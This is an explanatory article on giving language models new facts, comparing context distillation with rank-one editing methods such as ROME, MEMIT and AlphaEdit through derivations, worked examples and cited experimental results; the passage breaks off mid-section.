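# Context distillation and rank-one editing as ways to give a language model new facts

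## New facts for a trained language model

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. What it can state about the world comes from that text, so it lacks facts that emerged later. Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is an extreme case because its base version learned only from English text published before 1931. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems prepare training data, uses Talkie to measure how much later knowledge further training can add, with 100 test facts for each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. For most models, the training text ends only months or a few years before the present, but they too miss whatever changes after that.

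There are three ways to supply a missing fact. A user can put it in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. This is easy, but the model has the fact only while it is in the prompt, and a long prompt requires more computation for every question and uses up some of the limited text that the model can process. A developer can instead train the model further until the fact is in its parameters. Context distillation does this by training the model without a given text in its prompt to match the predictions it makes with that text in its prompt. The third way is to change only a few chosen parameters. Rank-one editing does this by adding a correction to a single parameter matrix, and the correction responds only to the part of an input that lies along one direction.

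Rank-one editing developed within a field usually called knowledge editing. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) traces the field to 2020. It defines an editing method as one that should change a model's answers on a chosen set of inputs, and on close variants of them, without changing its behavior on anything else. This definition covers rewordings of the new fact but does not mention conclusions that follow from it, and much of the later trouble involves those conclusions.

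### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes a next-token distribution, which gives the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Saying that a model "knows" where the Eiffel Tower is means that it assigns most of the probability to "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and after other wordings of the same request.

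Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

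The layer's attention component contributes $a$, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) contributes $m$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention collects information from earlier tokens and is the only component that moves anything from one position to another. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second weight matrix. After the last layer, the model reads its next-token distribution off the vector at the final position.

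To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model has to retrieve "Paris" from its weights and bring it to the last word of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result forward. When the prompt already contains the fact, attention can copy the answer directly from the earlier tokens.

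### Fine-tuning, adapters and KL divergence

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. The usual objective is the next-token loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before token $x_t$. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to each token that actually comes next. Training computes how the loss would change with each parameter and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it, many times over. For the sentence "Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S.", the loss falls as soon as the model expects "U.S." at the end. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the model would now also say that Jacobson's native country uses the dollar.

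Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. A cheaper and very common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction beside it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$, the rank, is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the $B$ and $A$ of a rank-16 correction have about 131,000 in total. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) train a new set of rank-16 corrections to all of a model's attention and MLP matrices for each new fact, and add each set to the weights before training the next. A rank-one edit changes a single matrix with $r = 1$ and replaces most of the training with a formula.

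Context distillation needs one more tool, a measure of how far apart two next-token distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $Q$ to $P$ is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the average log of the ratio between the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ give each token, weighted by $P$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. Suppose a model with "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in its prompt, called the teacher in distillation, gives Rome 90% and Paris 10%. The same model without that sentence, called the student, gives Rome 1% and Paris 99%. The divergence is about 3.8 with the teacher as $P$ (forward KL) and about 2.2 with the student as $P$ (reverse KL). Forward KL grows large when the student gives very little probability to something the teacher expects,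 because it weights the log ratios by the teacher's probabilities, whereas reverse KL weights them by the student's.

### Adding a fact and overwriting one

Papers on new facts often treat two different tasks as one. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) gives models short stories about invented people. One of them, Adam Jacobson, was born in the U.S., spent most of his adult life in South Korea, and moved to China after he retired. Models have no prior beliefs about him, so the story can add facts without changing what a model already believes about the U.S. To name the currency of Jacobson's native country, the model needs the new fact that he was born in the U.S. and the old fact that the U.S. uses the dollar.

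"The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", by contrast, contradicts what the model has already learned. Its training texts repeat many times that the tower is in Paris, along with many facts that depend on this, such as the tower's country, the river it stands near and the language of its ticket office. Some consequences of moving the tower are also unclear. Under the instructions for human raters in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), a text that puts the tower in Rome is consistent with a second text that puts the Champ de Mars, the park beside it, in Rome as well. It would be just as reasonable to assume that the tower has moved and the park has stayed in Paris.

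An overwrite therefore has to install the new answer and stop the old one from coming back, and methods that manage the first often fail at the second. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited a model to name Donald Trump as the U.S. president instead of Joe Biden. The model gave the new name when asked directly, but went back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first. With two recent editing methods, models reverted in more than 70% of test cases when the prompt began with an encyclopedia summary of the old answer. Xie and colleagues had selected their test cases for this kind of failure, so the figure doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. It does show that the old answer can survive an edit that looks perfect on standard tests. They traced part of the reversion to attention components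 in later layers, while the edits they examined had changed MLP weights.

Contradiction may also damage facts unrelated to the edit. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 compatible new ones. GPT-2 small, the model they studied most closely, still got about 93% of the first 2,000 right. When they trained it on facts that contradicted some of what it had just learned, accuracy on the unrelated 2,000 fell below 60%, even with only 10 to 100 contradictions. The models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, are small and old, and the researchers had taught them the contradicted facts shortly before, which only roughly approximates how a model learns facts in pretraining. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) replaced correct answers with plausible false ones in newer Qwen and Gemma models of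 up to 31 billion parameters, and reports that updates to popular knowledge propagate more errors.

Popular facts cause more trouble, which fits the idea that links between facts make overwriting hard. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, used Wikipedia to estimate how well established the facts in two standard editing benchmarks are. In one benchmark, 38% of the overwritten pairs, such as the UK and Europe, occur together in at least 1,000 articles. Changing such a fact can affect others. For example, moving the UK to Oceania could change which teams can win the European football championship. After fine-tuning on false replacements for such pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA-3.1 answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly.

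The evidence is mixed on whether overwriting a known fact is harder than adding a new one. *MMKU-Bench* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, found that training worked better for updates to familiar things than for unknown ones, perhaps because the model could build on structure it already had. When the new information was in the prompt instead, updates were harder. The claim that overwriting is harder therefore holds best for the whole task, which includes removing the old answer and its consequences. Just getting a model to produce the new answer may sometimes be easier when it already knows the subject.

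### Why the same fact works in the prompt and fails in the weights

Models also score low on related questions when the new fact contradicts nothing they already learned, as with Adam Jacobson. Liu and colleagues asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model questions such as what the currency of Jacobson's native country is. It got 8.0% right without the story and 63.1% with the story in the prompt. It got 12.0% after fine-tuning on the story and 16.0% after MEMIT, which extends the rank-one method to edit several layers. The fine-tuned model still correctly answered 88.2% of the plain questions, such as what the currency of the U.S. is, so a lack of general knowledge doesn't explain its low score.

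Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found an even larger gap between prompting and fine-tuning with statements about fictional celebrities. With the statements in its prompt, a model could name the celebrity from a description almost without error. After plain fine-tuning on the same statements, which always put the name first, accuracy on this task was near zero.

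The severity of the failure depends much on the training text. O'Neill and colleagues scored answers strictly, requiring the right conclusion, and leniently, also accepting a bare statement of the relevant fact. When they trained a model on one repeated sentence, its lenient score was 26 to 28 points higher than its strict score, because some answers recited the fact without using it. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. Supplying facts in the prompt can also fail. Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1-8B, when given retrieved facts, declined to answer 72.53% of the time even though the relevant facts were present.

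Still, the contrast is real, and it seems odd at first because the same network has taken in the same sentence both times. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) gives an example that makes it less odd. A model shown the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list will not start its next text with 64, because it has learned only that such lists are common. In the paper's notation, fine-tuning on a text $C$ shifts the model's general predictions $P(X)$ toward $C$, while prompting with $C$ gives $P(X \mid C)$, the model's predictions given $C$.

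Context distillation targets that second quantity. If the prompted model, called the teacher, already connects Adam Jacobson with dollars, its predictions reflect that connection. A student trained to match those predictions on suitable text might then learn the connection along with the fact. But the student can only learn what the teacher's predictions reveal on the transfer set, the texts on which the two are compared, and it can learn little from a teacher that reasons badly from its prompt.

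### From 2021 to 2026

Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation in December 2021, not to teach facts but to preserve the effect of a long prompt without including it in every input. The prompt contained fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. In February 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one editing of language models with ROME, a method they published to test their theory about where facts are stored. Snell, Klein and Zhong turned context distillation into a general procedure in *Learning by Distilling Context* (September 2022), applying it to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They stressed that the teacher and student start with identical weights and differ only in the input they receive, whereas in older forms of distillation a large model teaches a smaller one.

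In June 2023, Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues published *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*. They distilled one-sentence definitions of new people, events and products into models and compared the result with fine-tuning and existing editing methods. They knew of no earlier use of distillation for knowledge editing. They said they wanted a model to draw inferences from a new fact as it would if the fact were in the prompt.

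In May 2025 Lampinen and colleagues described a closely related remedy, in which a model draws inferences from documents in its prompt and those inferences are added to the fine-tuning data. Interest in self-distillation itself, where one model is both teacher and student, rose sharply in 2026. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained the student on text it wrote itself, which makes the method on-policy. Off-policy distillation uses text fixed in advance, usually the teacher's. Their tests included facts about natural disasters of 2025, and they reported better results than ordinary fine-tuning, with less damage to older abilities. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (February 2026) applied the same change to context distillation, and *MixSD* (May 2026) introduced a variant designed specifically to add facts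 while preserving general skills.

Whether on-policy training suits new facts is now in dispute. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (November 2026) found it consistently weaker than off-policy training on two sets of questions about documents. This does not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who mainly compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, but it gives reason to doubt that a method that works well for skills will work equally well for facts. The gap was largest when the document contained content the student could not have guessed. A student with no information about Adam Jacobson will seldom write the right country after his name, and in on-policy training the teacher can correct only what the student writes.

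## How rank-one editing writes a fact into the weights

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) works on facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an object, written $(s, r, o)$. In "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the relation is location in a city, and the object is Rome. A prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" expresses the subject and the relation, and the edit succeeds if the model completes it with the new object, $o^*$, instead of the old one. "Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S." has the same form, so a single edit can install it, but his years in South Korea and his move to China would each need a separate edit.

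Meng and colleagues first looked for the point in the computation where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves facts of this kind. They then changed a weight matrix at that point, partly to check that they had found the right place.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt that it completes correctly. The first run is normal, and the researchers save every hidden state, which is the vector at each token after each layer. Before the second run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. The model can then barely tell that the prompt concerns the Eiffel Tower, and the probability of "Paris" drops. The third run has the same noise, except that at one token and one layer the researchers put back the state they saved from the first run. If "Paris" recovers, that state carried information the model needed. The size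 of the recovery is the state's indirect effect,

$$IE = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

where the star marks the runs with noise in the subject, and "clean $h$" marks the restored state.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered nearly half of this loss, 8.7 percentage points on average, but only at the last token of the subject's name. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which was expected because the model computes its answer from them, but the effect at the subject's last token was a surprise.

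Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLPs and of attention separately, ten layers at a time because restoring a single layer made almost no difference. At the subject's last token, MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They also tested restoring a state while holding the MLPs at that token to their noisy outputs. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, so those states seem to matter mainly through what the MLPs above them compute. Holding attention to its noisy outputs did not cause the same loss.

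Individual facts can differ from these averages. When the model recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", the first word of the name. For some facts that the model is unsure of, no group of MLPs at the name's tokens stands out.

### How a model recalls a fact in one step

Tracing identifies states that matter, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from "Tower" to "Paris". The standard account comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) and is based on GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

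Recall begins at the last token of the subject's name, where MLPs in the early and middle layers add many of the subject's attributes to that token's vector. A token has no access to the tokens after it, so the choice of attributes can't depend on which one the rest of the prompt requires. Geva and colleagues listed the vocabulary words closest to these vectors. For Iron Man, the list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. That share fell by about 88% when the researchers switched off a run of early MLPs, and by less than 30% when they switched off attention instead.

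Meanwhile, information about the relation travels to the last token of the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then uses this information to extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the subject in those layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the last token whose top word was the model's final answer. On average, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th among the words readable from the subject's vector, so the attention layers were doing more than copying.

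Attention consists of many parallel units called heads, and some heads store links between particular subjects and attributes in their own weights. Geva and colleagues found such a link in 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39.3% of those in GPT-J. Editing only the MLPs leaves these links in place, which may help explain why old answers come back.

The account may also not fit every family of models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar pattern of large effects from early MLPs. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the largest effects came from attention in the early layers. Their tests did not fully agree. Cutting those attention layers out of the restored path barely reduced the effect,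 but a blunter intervention, setting the layers' outputs to zero, confirmed that they mattered.

### A weight matrix as a memory

ROME edits the second of an MLP's two weight matrices, $W$. The vector entering $W$ is the key, $k$, and the vector that $W$ returns is the value, $v$. (Attention has its own keys and values, which are unrelated.) In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s in which a single matrix stores many pairs of vectors at once by satisfying

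$$Wk \approx v$$

for all of them. In this picture, the key at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" identifies the subject, and the value contains what the layer adds about it. To edit a fact, one needs the subject's key, $k^*$, and a new value, $v^*$, that makes the model give the new answer.

To find the key, Meng and colleagues run the model on text that ends with the subject's name and record the vector entering $W$ at the last token. The preceding text affects this vector slightly, so they average it over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens.

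Finding the value takes some training, but of a vector and not of the weights. They replace the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$ and adjust $z$ by gradient descent to minimize

$$L(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] + D_{KL}\left(P_{m:=z}[x \mid p'] \,\|\, P[x \mid p']\right)$$

The notation $m:=z$ means that $z$ replaces the MLP's output. The first term is small when the model predicts "Rome" after the prompt $p$, whichever random opening $x_j$ comes before it. The second term is a KL divergence that keeps the model's predictions after the prompt $p'$, "The Eiffel Tower is a", close to what they were before the edit, so that the model still predicts that the Eiffel Tower is a tower. The $z$ that minimizes the sum of the two terms becomes $v^*$.

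Everything the edit adds about Rome is in $v^*$, and the loss rewards only the word "Rome". No term in it requires the model to infer that the tower's ticket staff now speak Italian. Still, $v^*$ can also encode some related content. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie often collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine.

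The procedure is the same for Adam Jacobson. His name produces a key even if the model has never seen it, and $W$ returns some vector for that key. ROME replaces this vector whether or not it encoded a birthplace, so adding a fact uses the same algebra as overwriting one.

### Deriving the update

It remains to change $W$ so that it returns $v^*$ for $k^*$ while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Put the keys that the matrix already handles side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$. If $W$ is the best least-squares fit to these pairs, it satisfies

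$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

The edited matrix $W'$ should fit the old pairs as well as it can, but it must get the new pair exactly right:

$$\text{minimize } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k^* = v^*$$

This is a standard constrained problem, and Lagrange multipliers solve it. There is one multiplier for each entry of the value, and together they form a vector $\Lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives

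$$W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^{*T}$$

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix removes $V$. With $C = KK^T$, what remains is $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k^{*T}$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$, which is symmetric, gives the edit:

$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k^*)^T$$

To find $\Lambda$, apply this matrix to $k^*$ and require the result to equal $v^*$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^T k^*}$$

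The numerator is the gap between the value the layer should return and the one it returns now. The correction to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

The same formula for $W'$ follows from minimizing $\|(W' - W)K\|^2$ under the same constraint, which changes the layer's outputs on ordinary keys as little as possible. This derivation doesn't assume that pretraining fitted $W$ by least squares, which is at best a rough description. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes ROME in this way, as preserving old outputs while memorizing a new one.

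Either way, the old values drop out and only $C$ is needed. $C$ is the covariance of the keys without subtracting their mean (the uncentered covariance), and researchers estimate it by running the model on Wikipedia text. For ROME, they can either sum or average the products $kk^T$, because the scale of $C$ cancels out of the formula.

### A worked example

With vectors of length two, the calculation fits on a few lines. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. Let the subject's key be $k^* = (1, 0)$ and the new value be $v^* = (0, 1)$. The denominator of $\Lambda$ is 1, and the numerator is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$. The edited matrix is

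$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three inputs show how far the edit reaches:

| Input key | Overlap with $k^*$ | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, the edited subject | 1 | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| $(0, 1)$, at a right angle to it | 0 | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
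| $(0.6, 0.8)$, partly similar | 0.6 | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(0, 1.4)$ |

The edited key returns the new value, and the key at a right angle to it returns what it did before. The third key receives 0.6 of the change, $(-0.6, 0.6)$, although nobody asked for an edit there. In general, the output for any key $k$ becomes

$$W'k = Wk + \frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^T k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^T k^*}\,(v^* - Wk^*)$$

The fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with $k^*$, and the edit affects an input only in that proportion.

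"The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "To visit the Eiffel Tower, I should travel to" produce almost the same key at the word "Tower", so a ROME edit made with one prompt also works for the other. Meng and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled for the purpose. After an edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new object to the old one on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. Related subjects have somewhat similar keys, so an edit is more likely to change their answers by mistake. The model preferred the right answer for them 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

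The same formula limits which questions the edit affects. The question "Which famous iron tower stands in Rome?" doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. If the keys for its words barely overlap with the key for "Eiffel Tower", the edited layer's output barely changes, and the edit may not affect the answer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in only one direction. In their example, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Multi-hop questions have a similar problem because they may reach the edited subject only through an unstated intermediate answer.

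### What the covariance matrix does

When $C$ is the identity, overlap is the ordinary dot product. Real keys are spread far less evenly across directions, and $C^{-1}$ shifts the edit away from the directions that the model uses heavily. Suppose that ordinary keys have nine times as much squared magnitude in their first entry as in their second, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and that $k^* = (1, 1)$. Without the correction for $C$, the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ would each receive half of the change. With it, the heavily used $(1,0)$ receives a tenth and $(0,1)$ receives nine tenths. The edited key $k^*$ still receives the full change, but the total squared disturbance to ordinary keys falls by almost two thirds.

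Estimating $C$ used to be the slow part of rank-one editing. According to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the usual procedure collects keys from about 44 million tokens for every edited layer, which takes around six hours per layer for GPT-J on one GPU. The formula needs $C$ to be invertible, so the sample must contain at least as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries, which is 16,384 for GPT-J. Gupta and colleagues found that a sample of about twice that size gave nearly the same results for GPT-J as the usual sample. Llama 2 needed more, but still under 0.3% of the usual amount.

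### MEMIT and many facts at once

ROME installs one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to install thousands together. They collect the keys of all the new facts in a matrix $K_1$ and their target values in $V_1$, and they drop the requirement that the edited matrix return each new value exactly. Errors on new facts and changes to old outputs now go into a single sum of squares, and the correction that minimizes it is

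$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)K_1^T\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^T\right)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^T$ over ordinary keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly the edit preserves their outputs. In the two-dimensional example with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT's formula would move the output for $k^*$ halfway to the target, from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. A smaller $C_0$ would move that output closer to the target but change the outputs for other keys more.

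MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it first finds the hidden state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then edits the layers in order. The edit to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current state and the target, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what is left, and so on until the edit to layer 8 closes the rest. Each edit changes the inputs to the layers above it, so MEMIT reruns the model before editing the next layer.

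After 10,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J preferred the new object in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT and 50.2% with ROME applied 10,000 times in a row, which is about what guessing would give. ROME's performance had begun to deteriorate by 32 edits. With only a few edits, ROME did slightly better than MEMIT on rephrased prompts, which Meng and colleagues attribute in the MEMIT paper to ROME's exact constraint. MEMIT's edits are as directional as ROME's, so it has to store "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as two separate facts.

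### AlphaEdit and protected keys

MEMIT trades new facts off against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid the trade by confining each correction to directions that the old keys don't use. They gather keys $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute a projection matrix $P$ that removes from any vector the part lying along those keys. A correction of the form $\Delta P$ then satisfies

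$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the layer's output for every protected key stays the same, however large the correction is. Fang and colleagues choose $\Delta$ to fit the new facts, with penalties for large corrections and for disturbing earlier edits.

Suppose that in two dimensions the protected key is $(0,1)$ and the new fact's key is $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $C$ as the identity, ROME would apply 0.8 of the intended change to the protected key. AlphaEdit would apply none, because its correction depends only on the first entry. The new fact's key has only 0.6 in that entry, so the correction must be stronger to have its full effect, and an input of $(1,0)$ would receive about 1.67 times the intended change. (This ignores the penalty on large corrections, which would weaken the edit.) Protecting some keys exactly can therefore disturb unprotected keys more.

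The protection is also less exact than the equation implies. The old keys are so varied that they use almost every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the old keys use it, is at most 0.01. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On related subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, AlphaEdit scored 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model, so the guarantee for the sampled keys doesn't extend to every neighboring fact. AlphaEdit's advantage also depends on the model, since MEMIT installed 98.6% of the new facts on GPT-J.

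Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same editing scores as the original paper on the same models. The method also worked on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-3B, but fewer than half of the edits succeeded on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. On the four models they tested with more edits, scores had dropped sharply by the time they reached 5,000. They suspect that Gemma 2 fails because it rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. ROME and its successors all rely on what they add to the output of $W$ reaching the residual stream unchanged.

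### Does it matter where the fact was?

ROME and MEMIT rest on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and traced each one through the network. For many of them, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine different layers and compared the success of each edit with the strength of the tracing effect at that layer.

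Edit success was almost unrelated to how much of the fact tracing located in the edited layer. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where tracing located more of the fact. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

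Hase and colleagues found that ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation in the scores for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when they scored rephrased prompts and neighboring subjects, used GPT-2 XL, or tried other editing methods. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing a fact's location might seem more useful. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The link between tracing and editing success was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same task as the tracing experiment.

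Tracing may help to choose one editing site for a whole model, even if it can't choose one for each fact. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name and to MLPs in the middle layers. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different tokens and layers of GPT-2 XL, edits at that token worked best, and those at around layer 18 carried over best to rephrased prompts. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped here.

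Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, a fact's present location needn't be the best place to edit it, and the low correlation is much less surprising. But the conjecture doesn't explain why Hase and colleagues could also use ROME to install new answers at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28, far from the middle. They suggest that tracing measures which states carry a fact during a normal run, while an edit depends on where a change can most influence the output. The results for Qwen models fit this view. Choe and colleagues traced recall in these models mainly to early attention, yet Suresh and Hariharan edited the MLPs of one with 99.8% success on CounterFact.

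If an edit works in almost any layer, its success is poor evidence that the model had stored the fact in the layer that was edited. Hase and colleagues propose that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, much of the old association may still be in the network.

Later evidence fits that proposal. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to install false facts and then placed a sentence before the test prompt. The success rate of the edits was 90.9% without the extra sentence and 72.7% when it contained an uncommon word connected with the old answer. In a model edited to say that Tim Cook works for Amazon, "Apple" gradually re-emerged in the later layers after a question about the iPhone and became the answer again. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome might fail in the same way in a conversation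 that has already mentioned the Seine.

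## How context distillation moves a fact from the prompt into the weights

Rank-one editing calculates a new weight matrix from a formula, whereas context distillation specifies only which predictions the model should make and uses gradient descent to find weights that produce them. Context distillation doesn't require anyone to know where the model stores a fact or to write the fact as a subject, relation and object, so the same procedure works for one sentence about Adam Jacobson and for a long article.

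Let $d$ be the text that contains the new fact. The teacher, which has $d$ in its prompt, keeps the original weights, and only the student trains. Each text in the transfer set $T$ has an opening $x$, such as a question, and a continuation $y$, such as an answer. Training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\left[\sum_t D_{KL}\left(p_0(\cdot \mid d, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

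where $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the student. At each position in $y$, the two models have read the same words, except that the teacher has also read $d$. The loss compares the probabilities they give to every token in the vocabulary. The token that actually comes next in $y$ plays no special part in this comparison and matters only as context for later positions.

Methods differ mainly in the source of the texts and the direction of the KL divergence. Both choices matter a great deal for facts.

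### The algorithm for one new entity

Padmanabhan and colleagues start from a name and a one-sentence definition. A generator, which can be GPT-3.5 or the model itself, reads the definition and writes five continuations of up to 40 tokens. If a continuation doesn't mention the name, the researchers put the name in front of it. For each continuation $c$, they compute the teacher's predictions with the definition in front and the student's predictions without it. The loss is the average divergence over the tokens after the name:

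$$L_c = \frac{1}{|c| - \ell}\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{|c|} D_{KL}\left(p_0(\cdot \mid d, c_{<j}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_{<j})\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the position of the name's last token. They take a gradient step on the student for each continuation and go through the set five times. To install many entities at once, they pool and shuffle all the continuations.

The loss starts after the name because the student's input doesn't show whom the sentence is about before then. Suppose a continuation begins "In his youth, Adam Jacobson". After "In his youth," the teacher already gives Jacobson's name a high probability, since its prompt describes him. Training the student to match the teacher at that point would make it predict Jacobson's name in any sentence that opens with those words.

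### Why most tokens change almost nothing

Suppose the teacher's prompt contains the sentence about Adam Jacobson's birth in the U.S., and another continuation reads "Adam Jacobson kept his savings in dollars". The teacher and student give "kept" about the same probability, because his birthplace has little bearing on that word. But his birthplace makes "dollars" much more likely, so the teacher gives that word a higher probability than the student does, and this difference should change the student's weights.

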